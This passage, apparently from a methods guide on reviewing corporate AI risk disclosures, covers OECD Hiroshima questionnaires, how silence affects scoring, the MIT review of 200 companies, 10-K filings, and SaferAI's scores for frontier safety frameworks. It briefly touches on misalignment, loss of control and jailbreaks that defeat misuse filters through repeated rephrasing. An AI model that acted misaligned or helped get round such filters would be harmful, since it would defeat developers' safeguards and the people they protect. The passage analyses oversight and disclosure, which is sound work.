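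The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act. A reviewer shouldn't treat signing as proof of good practice, or assume that a model report doesn't exist because it hasn't been published.

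New York's law will add little to any review with a cut-off date in 2026. Its framework requirements resemble California's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Questionnaires and the Hiroshima reports

Asking every company the same questions makes the answers easier to compare and shows reviewers who didn't reply. The Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to the companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The G7 group of large economies started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a questionnaire based on that code.

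In September 2025 the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as advisory firms and research and educational institutions (OECD, 2025). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now counts 25 reports in the first round.

Many of the organisations described red-teaming, and those with highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* adds that companies selling to consumers often publish system cards, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts. Companies that sell to businesses may therefore look worse in a public review even when their customers are well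 informed. Tools for marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon outside some large companies.

These findings describe what organisations said about themselves. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. A listing on the OECD's site is not a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation if someone discovers that its answers are inaccurate or that its conduct doesn't match them.

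The answers were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed their wide variation partly to the questionnaire's loose structure. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, some companies did not know whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy. A company that describes one well-tested model may look more careful than one that describes a policy covering fifty models, though the answers are about different things.

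A second version, launched in May 2026, should help because it has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have pledged to complete it, including Amazon, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will go into the OECD's next analysis.

Questionnaires are most useful for finding practices that companies haven't written down elsewhere. Reviewers can check an answer that links to a policy or test result, and should record any other answer as the company's own claim.

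### Journalism and whistleblowers

Reporters and employees can reveal that a company's conduct differs from its documents. For example, Politico reported that three of four developers had not yet given government testers access before release, which no company would have put in its safety framework.

Press coverage is very uneven. Reporters write far more about OpenAI than about a mid-sized insurer, so a lack of bad press about the insurer may only mean that nobody has investigated it. Reporters may also rely on sources they can't name, so a reviewer can't check their claims. It is safer to note any denial and to keep such reports separate from the main score unless a document or a response from the company confirms them.

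SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The new protections don't cover reports to journalists or outside reviewers. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised summaries of employee reports, which won't identify the companies either.

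### A working procedure

Reviewers can make their searches fair and repeatable by settling a few rules before they open the first document:

1. Set a cut-off date and use the latest version of each document that was public on that day.
2. Write down which types of document to search, which words to search for and how long to spend, then do the same for every company.
3. Save a dated copy of every document, along with its web address.
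4. Record each search that finds nothing, including where the reviewer looked, which words they used and when.
5. Decide what silence will mean before seeing which companies are silent.

The cut-off matters because documents change. Allison-Hope and colleagues used the latest reports available on 31 July 2025, though a few of the sustainability reports were more than a year old by then. In California, a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework. If it changes the framework on 10 September and publishes the new version on 8 October, a reviewer with a cut-off of 30 September will correctly score a version the company no longer follows, and the saved copy will let others see why.

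The search words need testing too. A search for "AI" that ignores capital letters will also find "maintain" and, on nearly every page of a shop's annual report, "retail". It will miss passages about "machine learning" or "automated decisions". Reviewers can try the words on a few reports they have read in full to see what the search misses.

Even an identical search can treat companies unequally. Allison-Hope and colleagues left out ordinary web pages and publicity material to keep the search manageable, but a help page may be the only place where a retailer explains how its chatbot uses customer data. Before publishing, reviewers can send each company its results and ask what the search missed, giving every company the same deadline to reply. They should accept only documents that were already public at the cut-off date, or companies could improve their scores by writing a policy in reply.

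### What silence does to a score

A reviewer who finds no evidence of a practice can report only "no evidence found", because reporting "does not do it" requires evidence that the company lacks the practice, such as a statement that it doesn't use outside evaluators.

Suppose reviewers look for ten measures at two companies and give one point for each measure they find. Company A has published evidence of six, says it doesn't take one of the others, and says nothing about the remaining three. Company B has published evidence of seven and says it doesn't take the other three.

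| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the measure | 6 | 7 |
| Company says it does not take the measure | 1 | 3 |
| No evidence found | 3 | 0 |
| Score if silence counts as zero | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Score if reviewers leave silence out | 6/7 = 86% | 7/10 = 70% |

Company B is ahead of Company A under one rule and behind it under the other. If Company A's published claims are accurate, it could be taking anywhere from six to nine of the measures, so its true figure is between 60% and 90%.

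Leaving items a company doesn't mention out of its score also rewards companies for saying less. If Company B deleted its three admissions, its score would rise from 70% to 100% without any change in what it does. Participants in the Hiroshima process told the OECD that ranking their reports could penalise honesty, as this rule would.

Counting silence as zero removes that reward and is usually the better rule, as long as the reviewer describes the result as a score for publicly documented measures. The number of silences should appear beside the score. Company A's entry would then read "60%, with no public evidence on three measures", which makes clear that the company may still have those three. The rule still gives Company B no credit for its candour, so a reviewer who wants to encourage openness could score disclosure separately. Company B would get 10 out of 10 for disclosure, and Company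 A 7.

Some information can't reasonably be public, such as the confidential incident reports in California or the exact signs by which a bank detects a cloned voice. If an indicator depends on such information, the reviewer should drop it for every company, because dropping it only for companies that don't disclose it would reward silence. The reviewer should code redactions separately, as "withheld", since a redaction at least shows that the information exists. SB 53 lets developers remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow.

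A missing disclosure also matters more when the company has a duty to make it. A large developer in California must say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. If its system card and other release documents don't mention outside evaluators, the developer may have broken the law, and the reviewer has good reason to ask about the omission.

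## Coding what large companies say about AI risks

Saeri and colleagues covered 200 companies in their review, published in autumn 2026. That was too many for them to read every page each company had published, so they used software to find the relevant passages and a language model to label them, and people made the final decisions. They released their data and code, so readers can follow the method closely and see where errors could enter.

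### From 1,000 companies to 539 documents

The team ranked the world's listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, then selected the top 100 and a random 100 from ranks 101 to 1000. This covered all of the largest companies and let the team estimate results for the other 900 without coding them all. Of the 200 companies, 89 have their headquarters in the United States and 26 in China.

For each company, the team ran two Google searches limited to the company's own website. One searched for "AI" with "framework", and the other for "AI" with words such as "governance" or "bias". To choose these words, the team gathered relevant documents from ten varied companies, then compared possible searches on sensitivity (the share of those documents a search found) and precision (the share of its results that were relevant). The team prioritised sensitivity, which makes sense because a reviewer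 can discard an irrelevant result later but cannot code a document that the search missed.

Several companies' websites produced nothing useful, so the team also collected every company's latest annual report by hand. Language-model agents then searched other places, such as subsidiaries' websites, and found 82 of the documents in the final set.

The searches produced 13,999 results. A language model recommended keeping or dropping each one, and its recommendations matched a person's in 80% of the 86 decisions the team compared. A person reviewed everything the model recommended keeping and scanned the rest for mistakes. Without these checks, 80% agreement would be too low to rely on the model's recommendations.

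The team excluded marketing material, job adverts and advice to other companies. It also excluded system cards, because they describe individual models and the team had not searched for them systematically. Excluding them makes little difference for a retailer, but for an AI developer it removes some of the documents most likely to cover dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

The final set contained 539 documents, including 223 annual reports. The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The team selected 637 documents and dropped 89 because of broken links, duplicates and outdated versions, which leaves 548. The paper also gives 541 as the number of English-language documents, which is more than the whole set. These differences are too small to affect the main results, but a log with one line per document would make them easy to resolve.

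In June 2026 the team invited companies to correct its records. It found email addresses for 178 companies, delivered 173 messages and received 16 replies. The other 157 companies did not confirm that their lists were complete, and the messages may not have reached anyone who knew whether they were. Companies could also suggest newer documents. The supplement quotes an SAP handbook dated May 2026, about three months after the main search ended, so the reviewers may have judged some companies on more recent evidence than others.

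### From documents to yes-or-no answers

Software searched the documents for 165 terms, from general ones such as "machine learning" to specific ones such as "prompt injection". It took up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) of text around each match and merged matches that were close together. This produced 7,085 passages. A fluent reader searched seven Chinese-language documents separately.

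GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, then judged whether the company acknowledged an AI risk in each passage and, if so, which of the 24 risks it was. The model also had to quote its evidence and rate its confidence. Its instructions excluded descriptions of AI products that mentioned no risk, privacy worries unrelated to AI, and other people's opinions, such as a shareholder proposal printed in a company's report.

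For example, Intel warns in one passage that models trained on internet data may amplify society's biases. It also warns that people can manipulate these models into producing misinformation and phishing emails. GPT-5.2 labelled the first warning as discrimination and the second as fraud. Both labels are reasonable, but another coder might have added a disinformation label.

A person then reviewed all the labels for each company and risk, checked the original documents where necessary, and decided yes or no. One clear sentence was enough for a yes, so a company that mentioned discrimination once got the same result as one that wrote a chapter about it.

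This final check is better at removing wrong labels than at finding missing ones. The reviewer sees each label with its quotation and can spot a mistake, but nothing prompts them to look for the only relevant sentence in a 300-page report if the model missed it. The remaining errors therefore probably make companies appear to say less about AI risks than they do.

### Checking the language model against people

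To test the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages, some with an acknowledged risk and some without. Saeri and colleagues measured agreement on the first question with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree. For the second question they used Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they used in total. If one coder chooses discrimination and fraud and the other chooses discrimination and disinformation, they share one of three labels, so their similarity is 0.33.

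| Question | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? (kappa) | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Which risks does it acknowledge? (Jaccard) | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.64 |

The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. A kappa of 0.43 between two people suggests that the coding rule is open to interpretation, and the model and a person can agree because both misread a passage in the same way.

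Reviewers also need to be careful when using a sample like this one to estimate how much the model misses. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 7,000 passages as acknowledging a risk. People check 250 flagged and 250 unflagged passages, confirming 225 of the flagged ones and finding a risk acknowledged in 10 of the unflagged ones. Within the sample, the model found 225 of 235 real acknowledgements, or 96%.

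But the sample contains one in eight of the flagged passages and only one in 20 of the unflagged ones. Scaling up the sample counts gives 1,800 real acknowledgements among the flagged passages and 200 among the unflagged, so the model found 90% of the 2,000 total. The 10% it missed is more than twice the share it missed in the sample.

Even a well-designed random sample provides little evidence about rare risks. Only one of the 200 companies acknowledged multi-agent risks, so 500 random passages may contain no example. A reviewer who wants to report that no company mentions a risk should first test the model on passages known to mention it, for instance from developers outside the sample. Otherwise, the model could have found no mentions because it failed to recognise the risk.

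Reviewers can reduce these problems by having at least two people code the test passages before they see the model's answers. They should also report agreement separately for each risk, and set some passages aside for a final test after they finish adjusting the instructions.

### What the companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each. Five risks made up just over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and devaluation of human effort.

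The table compares some of the results with the answers from the Delphi study of 272 experts. The last column gives the probability of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards.

| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Estimate for the top 1000 | Experts' probability of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
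| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 10.6% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% | 50% |

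Companies did not acknowledge the most severe risks more often than the others. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, but with only 23 risks, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate negative or weak positive relationship, but they rule out a strong tendency for companies to write more about the risks that experts consider more severe.

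Among the top 100, companies in the information sector acknowledged 7.1 risks on average. Financial companies averaged 2.9 and electronics manufacturers 3.0. The group that includes mining, oil, food and car companies averaged 0.6.

Saeri and colleagues found that companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance of acknowledgement. This could partly be because technology companies write more about AI in general, and the experts rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to almost every risk. Companies in finance and electronics manufacturing acknowledged about the same number of risks, even though the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to most risks and electronics manufacturing only moderately vulnerable.

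When experts considered a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, its largest companies did not acknowledge that risk 77% of the time. Eleven large financial companies, including JPMorgan, acknowledged AI-enabled fraud, while another ten did not.

The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 4.7 for infrastructure providers, 3.8 for developers of specialised AI and 3.0 for deployers. These groups overlap, and 96 of the 100 companies are deployers, so the deployers' average is almost the same as the average for all 100.

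Of the 13 general-purpose developers, 11 (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two (15%), Google and IBM, acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Experts rated these developers' responsibility slightly higher for misalignment (4.9 out of 5) than for discrimination (4.6).

The gap is striking but needs two qualifications. The 13 companies include the chip designer AMD and the phone operator China Mobile, but exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not publicly listed. Leaving out system cards also affects the results for misalignment more than those for discrimination, because companies often mention discrimination in their statements of AI principles. The 15% therefore fairly describes these developers' corporate documents, but may understate what they have published about misalignment overall.

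### Estimating the top 1000 from 200 companies

Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk. Half of their sample of 200 companies comes from the top 100, which is only a tenth of the 1,000, so they could not simply add up the results.

Each company in the top 100 therefore counts once. Each of the other 100 counts nine times, because it represents nine companies from ranks 101 to 1000. In the top 100, 32% acknowledged no risk. The published estimate implies that the figure in the random sample was 65%:

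(100 × 32% + 900 × 65%) ÷ 1000 = 61.7%

Without weights, the estimate would have been 97 out of 200, or 48.5%, which would have overstated how forthcoming large companies are in general.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 70%. The team examined every company in the top 100, so only the random sample contributes sampling error. Its standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. This shrinks slightly because the team examined 100 of the 900 companies, a substantial share. It shrinks again because those 900 make up 90% of the total. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval:

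1.96 × 0.9 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) × √(1 − 100 ÷ 900) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for missed documents or coding errors. If the reviewers overlooked the only acknowledgement by each of five of the 65 silent companies in the random sample, those five would represent 45 companies, and the estimate would fall from 61.7% to 57.2%.

Weighting also makes rare findings sensitive to a single company. The estimate that 0.9% of the top 1000 acknowledge competitive dynamics comes entirely from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which counts as nine companies out of 1,000. Estimates for small groups are even less reliable. The random sample contained only two general-purpose developers, so the interval for the share of these developers in the top 1000 that acknowledge misalignment runs from 6.5% to 93.5%. For questions about developers, the results for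 the 13 in the top 100 are much more useful.

### Why a study of responses counts acknowledgements

The full title of the MIT review is a question about how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, and MIT Sloan had announced that the team would examine whether organisations were responding. But the review's main results are about companies acknowledging the risks, which is the weakest kind of response.

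The team also tried to code mitigations, using the same passages and language model, and planned to match each one to the risk it addressed. People and the model agreed reasonably well on whether a passage reported any mitigation, but poorly on which one it was, with agreement scores of 0.25 to 0.48 between the model and people and 0.24 to 0.42 between people. Saeri and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to their draft list of categories, which they later revised heavily, and to the lack of detail in what companies wrote.

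They therefore published only the overall result, that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a risk. The 62% figure does not mean that most large companies do nothing about AI risks.

Dropping the detailed results was sensible, because with agreement that low, a table of mitigations would have depended heavily on who did the coding. But dropping them leaves the more important question open, and a better language model would not solve the problem if the companies' reports lack the necessary information.

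Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to make companies state which mitigation addresses which risk. The second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire has no question about this, so a company could complete it without naming any of the risks it faces. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closer because it requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding each one. If companies published these lists and added the relevant risks, reviewers would have to guess much less.

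### AI risks in US annual filings

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, covered many more companies but only one type of document, the annual Form 10-K filing. They searched more than 30,000 of these filings, covering 2020 to 2024, from over 7,000 US-listed companies.

Their software searched for 17 terms and found more than 110,000 matches. The researchers checked 385 of these by hand, and all but two were about AI. The search was therefore very precise, but this check could not measure how many relevant sentences the search missed.

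The share of companies mentioning AI in the risk section of their filings rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Twenty-six percent of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the section describing their business. These companies may worry about AI even when it isn't central to what they do, or their lawyers may have added a standard warning.

To find out what the companies were warning about, two researchers hand-coded sentences from 50 of them. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and another 20 that first mentioned AI as a risk in 2024 but did not mention it in their business section. Of the 495 sentences they extracted, 51 were headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI" that described no risk, even though the search had almost no false matches.

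Two coders sorted the remaining 444 sentences into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks. A sentence could belong to more than one group. Legal risks included the cost of complying with new laws, and competitive risks included falling behind rivals. Companies devoted an average of 11 sentences to legal risks, eight to competitive risks and five to societal risks. The coders agreed least on competitive risks, with a kappa of 0.60. Kappa was at least 0.75 for the other groups.

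Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divided societal risks further using the MIT list. Cyberattacks and weapons were the most common, appearing in the filings of 27 of the 50 companies. The researchers found nothing in the filings on environmental harm, job losses or dangerous capabilities. They also noticed that the big technology companies tended to blame societal risks on others, such as customers who misuse a model, and seldom discussed their own part in creating them.

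Risks that the 50 companies' filings leave out may still appear elsewhere among the 7,000. For example, JPMorgan was not among the 50, and its filing for 2024 warns that AI may displace workers, according to excerpts collected by Saeri and colleagues. Their review also found that 16 of the top 100 companies mentioned environmental harm, partly because it covered sustainability reports and other documents.

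In the filings study, 43% of companies mentioned AI as a risk, while the MIT team estimates that 38% of the top 1000 acknowledged an AI risk. The MIT figure is no higher even though it covers larger companies, more documents and a later date. This is probably in part because many of its companies are outside the US and don't file a 10-K.

Common business worries also have no obvious place on the MIT list. "Competitive dynamics" there means racing to release unsafe systems, not losing customers to a rival with better AI. A company that warned only about losing customers would count as acknowledging a risk in the filings study, but probably not under the MIT rule. Some of the 32 companies in the top 100 counted as silent may therefore discuss AI as a danger to their own profits.

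### Governance measures at 2,972 companies

The AI Company Data Initiative looks for policies and procedures rather than named risks. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, runs it with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Their *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The questions draw on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

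About 44% of the companies publicly describe an AI strategy, and 40% report that their board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. 31% claim to offer training in AI, but only 12% provide structured, comprehensive training. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies tend to describe governance in general terms and rarely show how it works from day to day.

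These results cover a higher level of response than the MIT results, because a human oversight policy is at least a commitment. But a "yes" means only that the company reports having the policy.

Investors who support the initiative can each nominate up to 100 companies from their portfolios. Because of this selection, the percentages describe only these 2,972 companies and, unlike the MIT estimate, can't be extended to a larger group with a margin of error.

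It is not entirely clear what evidence the figures are based on. The executive summary describes the data as publicly available, while Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes both public disclosures and survey responses. If survey answers count, a company that replied could get credit for a practice it has never published, so readers would want separate results for companies that replied and those that didn't.

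People repeating the findings can easily mistake a company's silence about a practice for evidence that it doesn't follow the practice. The report states that 72% of companies "do not report conducting any impact assessment" of AI, but an article from Thomson Reuters says that 72% conduct no such assessments. *In Data*, from the Foundation's own news platform, Context, makes a similar change to the findings of an earlier edition. It explains that the edition reviewed public data on more than 1,000 companies, then reports that most companies do not consider the potential harms of deploying AI.

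| Study | Companies | Documents | What counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 200, representing the world's 1,000 largest listed companies | Annual reports, policies, AI principles and others | Acknowledging one of 24 risks | 38% of the top 1000 acknowledge at least one |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | More than 7,000 listed in the US | 10-K filings | Mentioning AI in the risk section | 43% do so for 2024 |
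| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972, some nominated by investors | Public disclosures, possibly with survey answers | Reporting a policy or procedure | 44% describe an AI strategy, 12.4% report a human oversight policy |

### Typical coding errors

Even a long list of search terms misses some relevant passages. For example, a lender might warn that its "automated credit models" may treat some applicants unfairly. Neither the 17 terms in the filings study nor the 165 in the MIT review would match this warning unless a more familiar term appeared nearby. Adding "model" to the list would catch it, but would also match every mention of a business model or a new car model.

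Companies can get more credit than they deserve for boilerplate, the standard wording that companies reuse. JPMorgan's filing for 2024 and the filing for 2025 by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, warn in almost the same sentence that criminals could use AI to create convincing false identities and manipulate verification processes. The MIT team counted both as acknowledgements, correctly under its rule, but the shared wording is weak evidence that either company has studied the problem. Reviewers could compare sentences across companies to find such copies, and record whether a passage includes anything specific to the company, such as an affected product or a past incident.

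Some passages fit two categories. L'Oréal's code of ethics describes a tool that recommends skin products but works less well on certain skin tones. The company planned to offer it only to some customers, which raised concerns about denying it to others. The MIT supplement uses this passage as an example of both unequal performance and discrimination. Both labels are defensible because the tool's accuracy and customers' access to it are different problems. But applying both can make a company that discusses one case appear to have acknowledged twice as many risks as a company whose coder chose a single label.

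The choice of categories can change what a passage seems to be about. The MIT team's examples of devaluation of human effort include the chip designer Qualcomm's warning that using AI could cost it intellectual property rights. The filings study classifies worries about intellectual property as a legal risk, and gave only one of the 50 companies the "devaluation" label. Some of the 25% of top companies that acknowledged devaluation in the MIT review may therefore have been worried about who owns their work, rather than about what AI will do to artists and writers. Separate codes for harm to the company and harm to other people would distinguish these concerns.

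Coders can also mistake a rule or a comment about someone else for an acknowledgement. The energy equipment maker GE Vernova requires suppliers to keep a list of trusted data sources as a guard against attackers who corrupt training data. The MIT supplement lists this requirement as an acknowledgement of security risks, although it is also a mitigation. Wolters Kluwer's acknowledgement of competitive dynamics comes from a guide to responsible AI, which warns that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners". The warning concerns other companies, and the guide resembles the advice to outsiders that the team meant to exclude. Without that sentence, the estimate for competitive dynamics would be zero.

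## Scoring safety frameworks against fixed criteria

The MIT team's yes-or-no codes suit a sample in which many companies say nothing about AI risks. The same codes would barely distinguish between frontier developers, nearly all of whom discuss weapons or cyberattacks in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI instead give each framework a percentage score for how fully it describes each of 65 practices.

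The review covers twelve companies and leaves out six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework. The reviewers read only the frameworks. They had used all public documents for SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, but this could favour companies that publish a lot, and it was hard to tell what an older document showed about later models. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, but did not commit to it in the framework that SaferAI scored.

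### The 65 criteria and their weights

The criteria, borrowed from older high-risk industries, follow a model of AI risk management that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues published in 2025. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so SaferAI both set the criteria and scored the frameworks against them.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which risks the company tracks, how it looks for new ones, and how each could lead to harm | 9 |
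| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, and measurable limits that keep it there | 15 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they keep working | 21 |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result | 20 |

Each dimension carries 25% of the total, but the weights within a dimension vary a lot. Coverage of known risks is half of a group worth 40% of risk identification, so its share of the total is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings has the smallest share, 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.19%. None of the twelve companies makes that promise, and making it would add less than a fifth of a point to a company's score. SaferAI publishes every score, so a reader who considers independent findings essential can change the weight and recalculate.

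| Score | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | A partial answer with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scoring steps are smaller at the ends because the reviewers wanted to separate a practice a company ignores from one it mentions in passing. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

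For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the reviewers recorded a score, the quotations supporting it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. These records total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per pair. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

### Risk tolerance and if-then pairs

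Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation is willing to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given amount of harm over a given period. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much risk there is, usually something the model can do. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The developer sets a threshold for each indicator, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the safeguards fall short, the developer stops development or deployment until they improve.

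Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. It tests the model by having it attack a fully patched practice network. It estimates that if the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, the yearly chance of such damage without safeguards is 10%. The developer therefore sets its risk threshold at a 20% success rate, and beyond that point its safeguards must cut the risk by at least 90%.

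The developer might decide that its filter must block 95% of attack requests. If the risk were proportional to the share of criminals who got an answer, and each criminal asked only once, the yearly chance would drop to 0.5%. But criminals can rephrase a request and try again. If each try is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting through, and the yearly chance is still about 6.4%. To stay within its tolerance, the developer would need a filter that blocks about 99.5% of requests, since 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%, which leaves a yearly chance of 0.95%.

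A pair of thresholds can therefore look strict and still allow far more risk than the company has said it will accept. SaferAI separately scores whether companies show that each pair keeps risk within the company's tolerance. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, for explaining why models with certain capabilities need a certain level of security.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real frameworks contain few that could replace them. OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for self-improving AI, which is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

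### Two companies on one criterion

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company defines a risk tolerance, at least in words. To meet it fully, the company must clearly state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, though it can do this by describing a scenario.

Meta scored 75%. For each area of risk, it lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It says the capability levels that concern it bring a "heightened risk of severe harm", but does not define severe harm, and it explicitly sets no tolerance for misalignment.

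The gap between the two seems fair, but Meta's 75% looks generous. Meta's list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how likely one would have to be before Meta held back a model. xAI gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but scored only 50% because it set no tolerance for loss of control. Another reviewer might reasonably have put xAI first. SaferAI publishes the quotations, so anyone can make that argument.

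The criterion carries about 2.3% of the total score, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is worth 1.5 points overall. Meta's final lead is smaller than that, at 21% to 20%, so a few sentences on risk tolerance in Google DeepMind's framework would have reversed the order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers conduct and research, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

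### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
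| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. For this, the reviewers wanted evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities would not cause harm on its own, but most companies offered research plans or nothing.

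Companies also wrote little about who could overrule a commercial decision. Only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal management-level risk committee. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit of AI risks.

G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this, and its advice may simply have made the framework better. Still, the ranking would be more convincing if someone outside SaferAI had scored G42.

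SaferAI's results give Meta 33% for key risk indicators, but Meta's scores on the three criteria (50%, 0% and 25%) average 25% under the stated weights. One of the method's exceptions might explain the difference. If it is an error, correcting it would lower Meta's total by less than half a point.

### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best peer on each criterion. The four equally weighted criteria on decision-making show how it works. The best score on each criterion happens to belong to one of these three companies.

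| Criterion | G42 | NVIDIA | Microsoft | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each key risk | 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| A risk committee at management level | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 50% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
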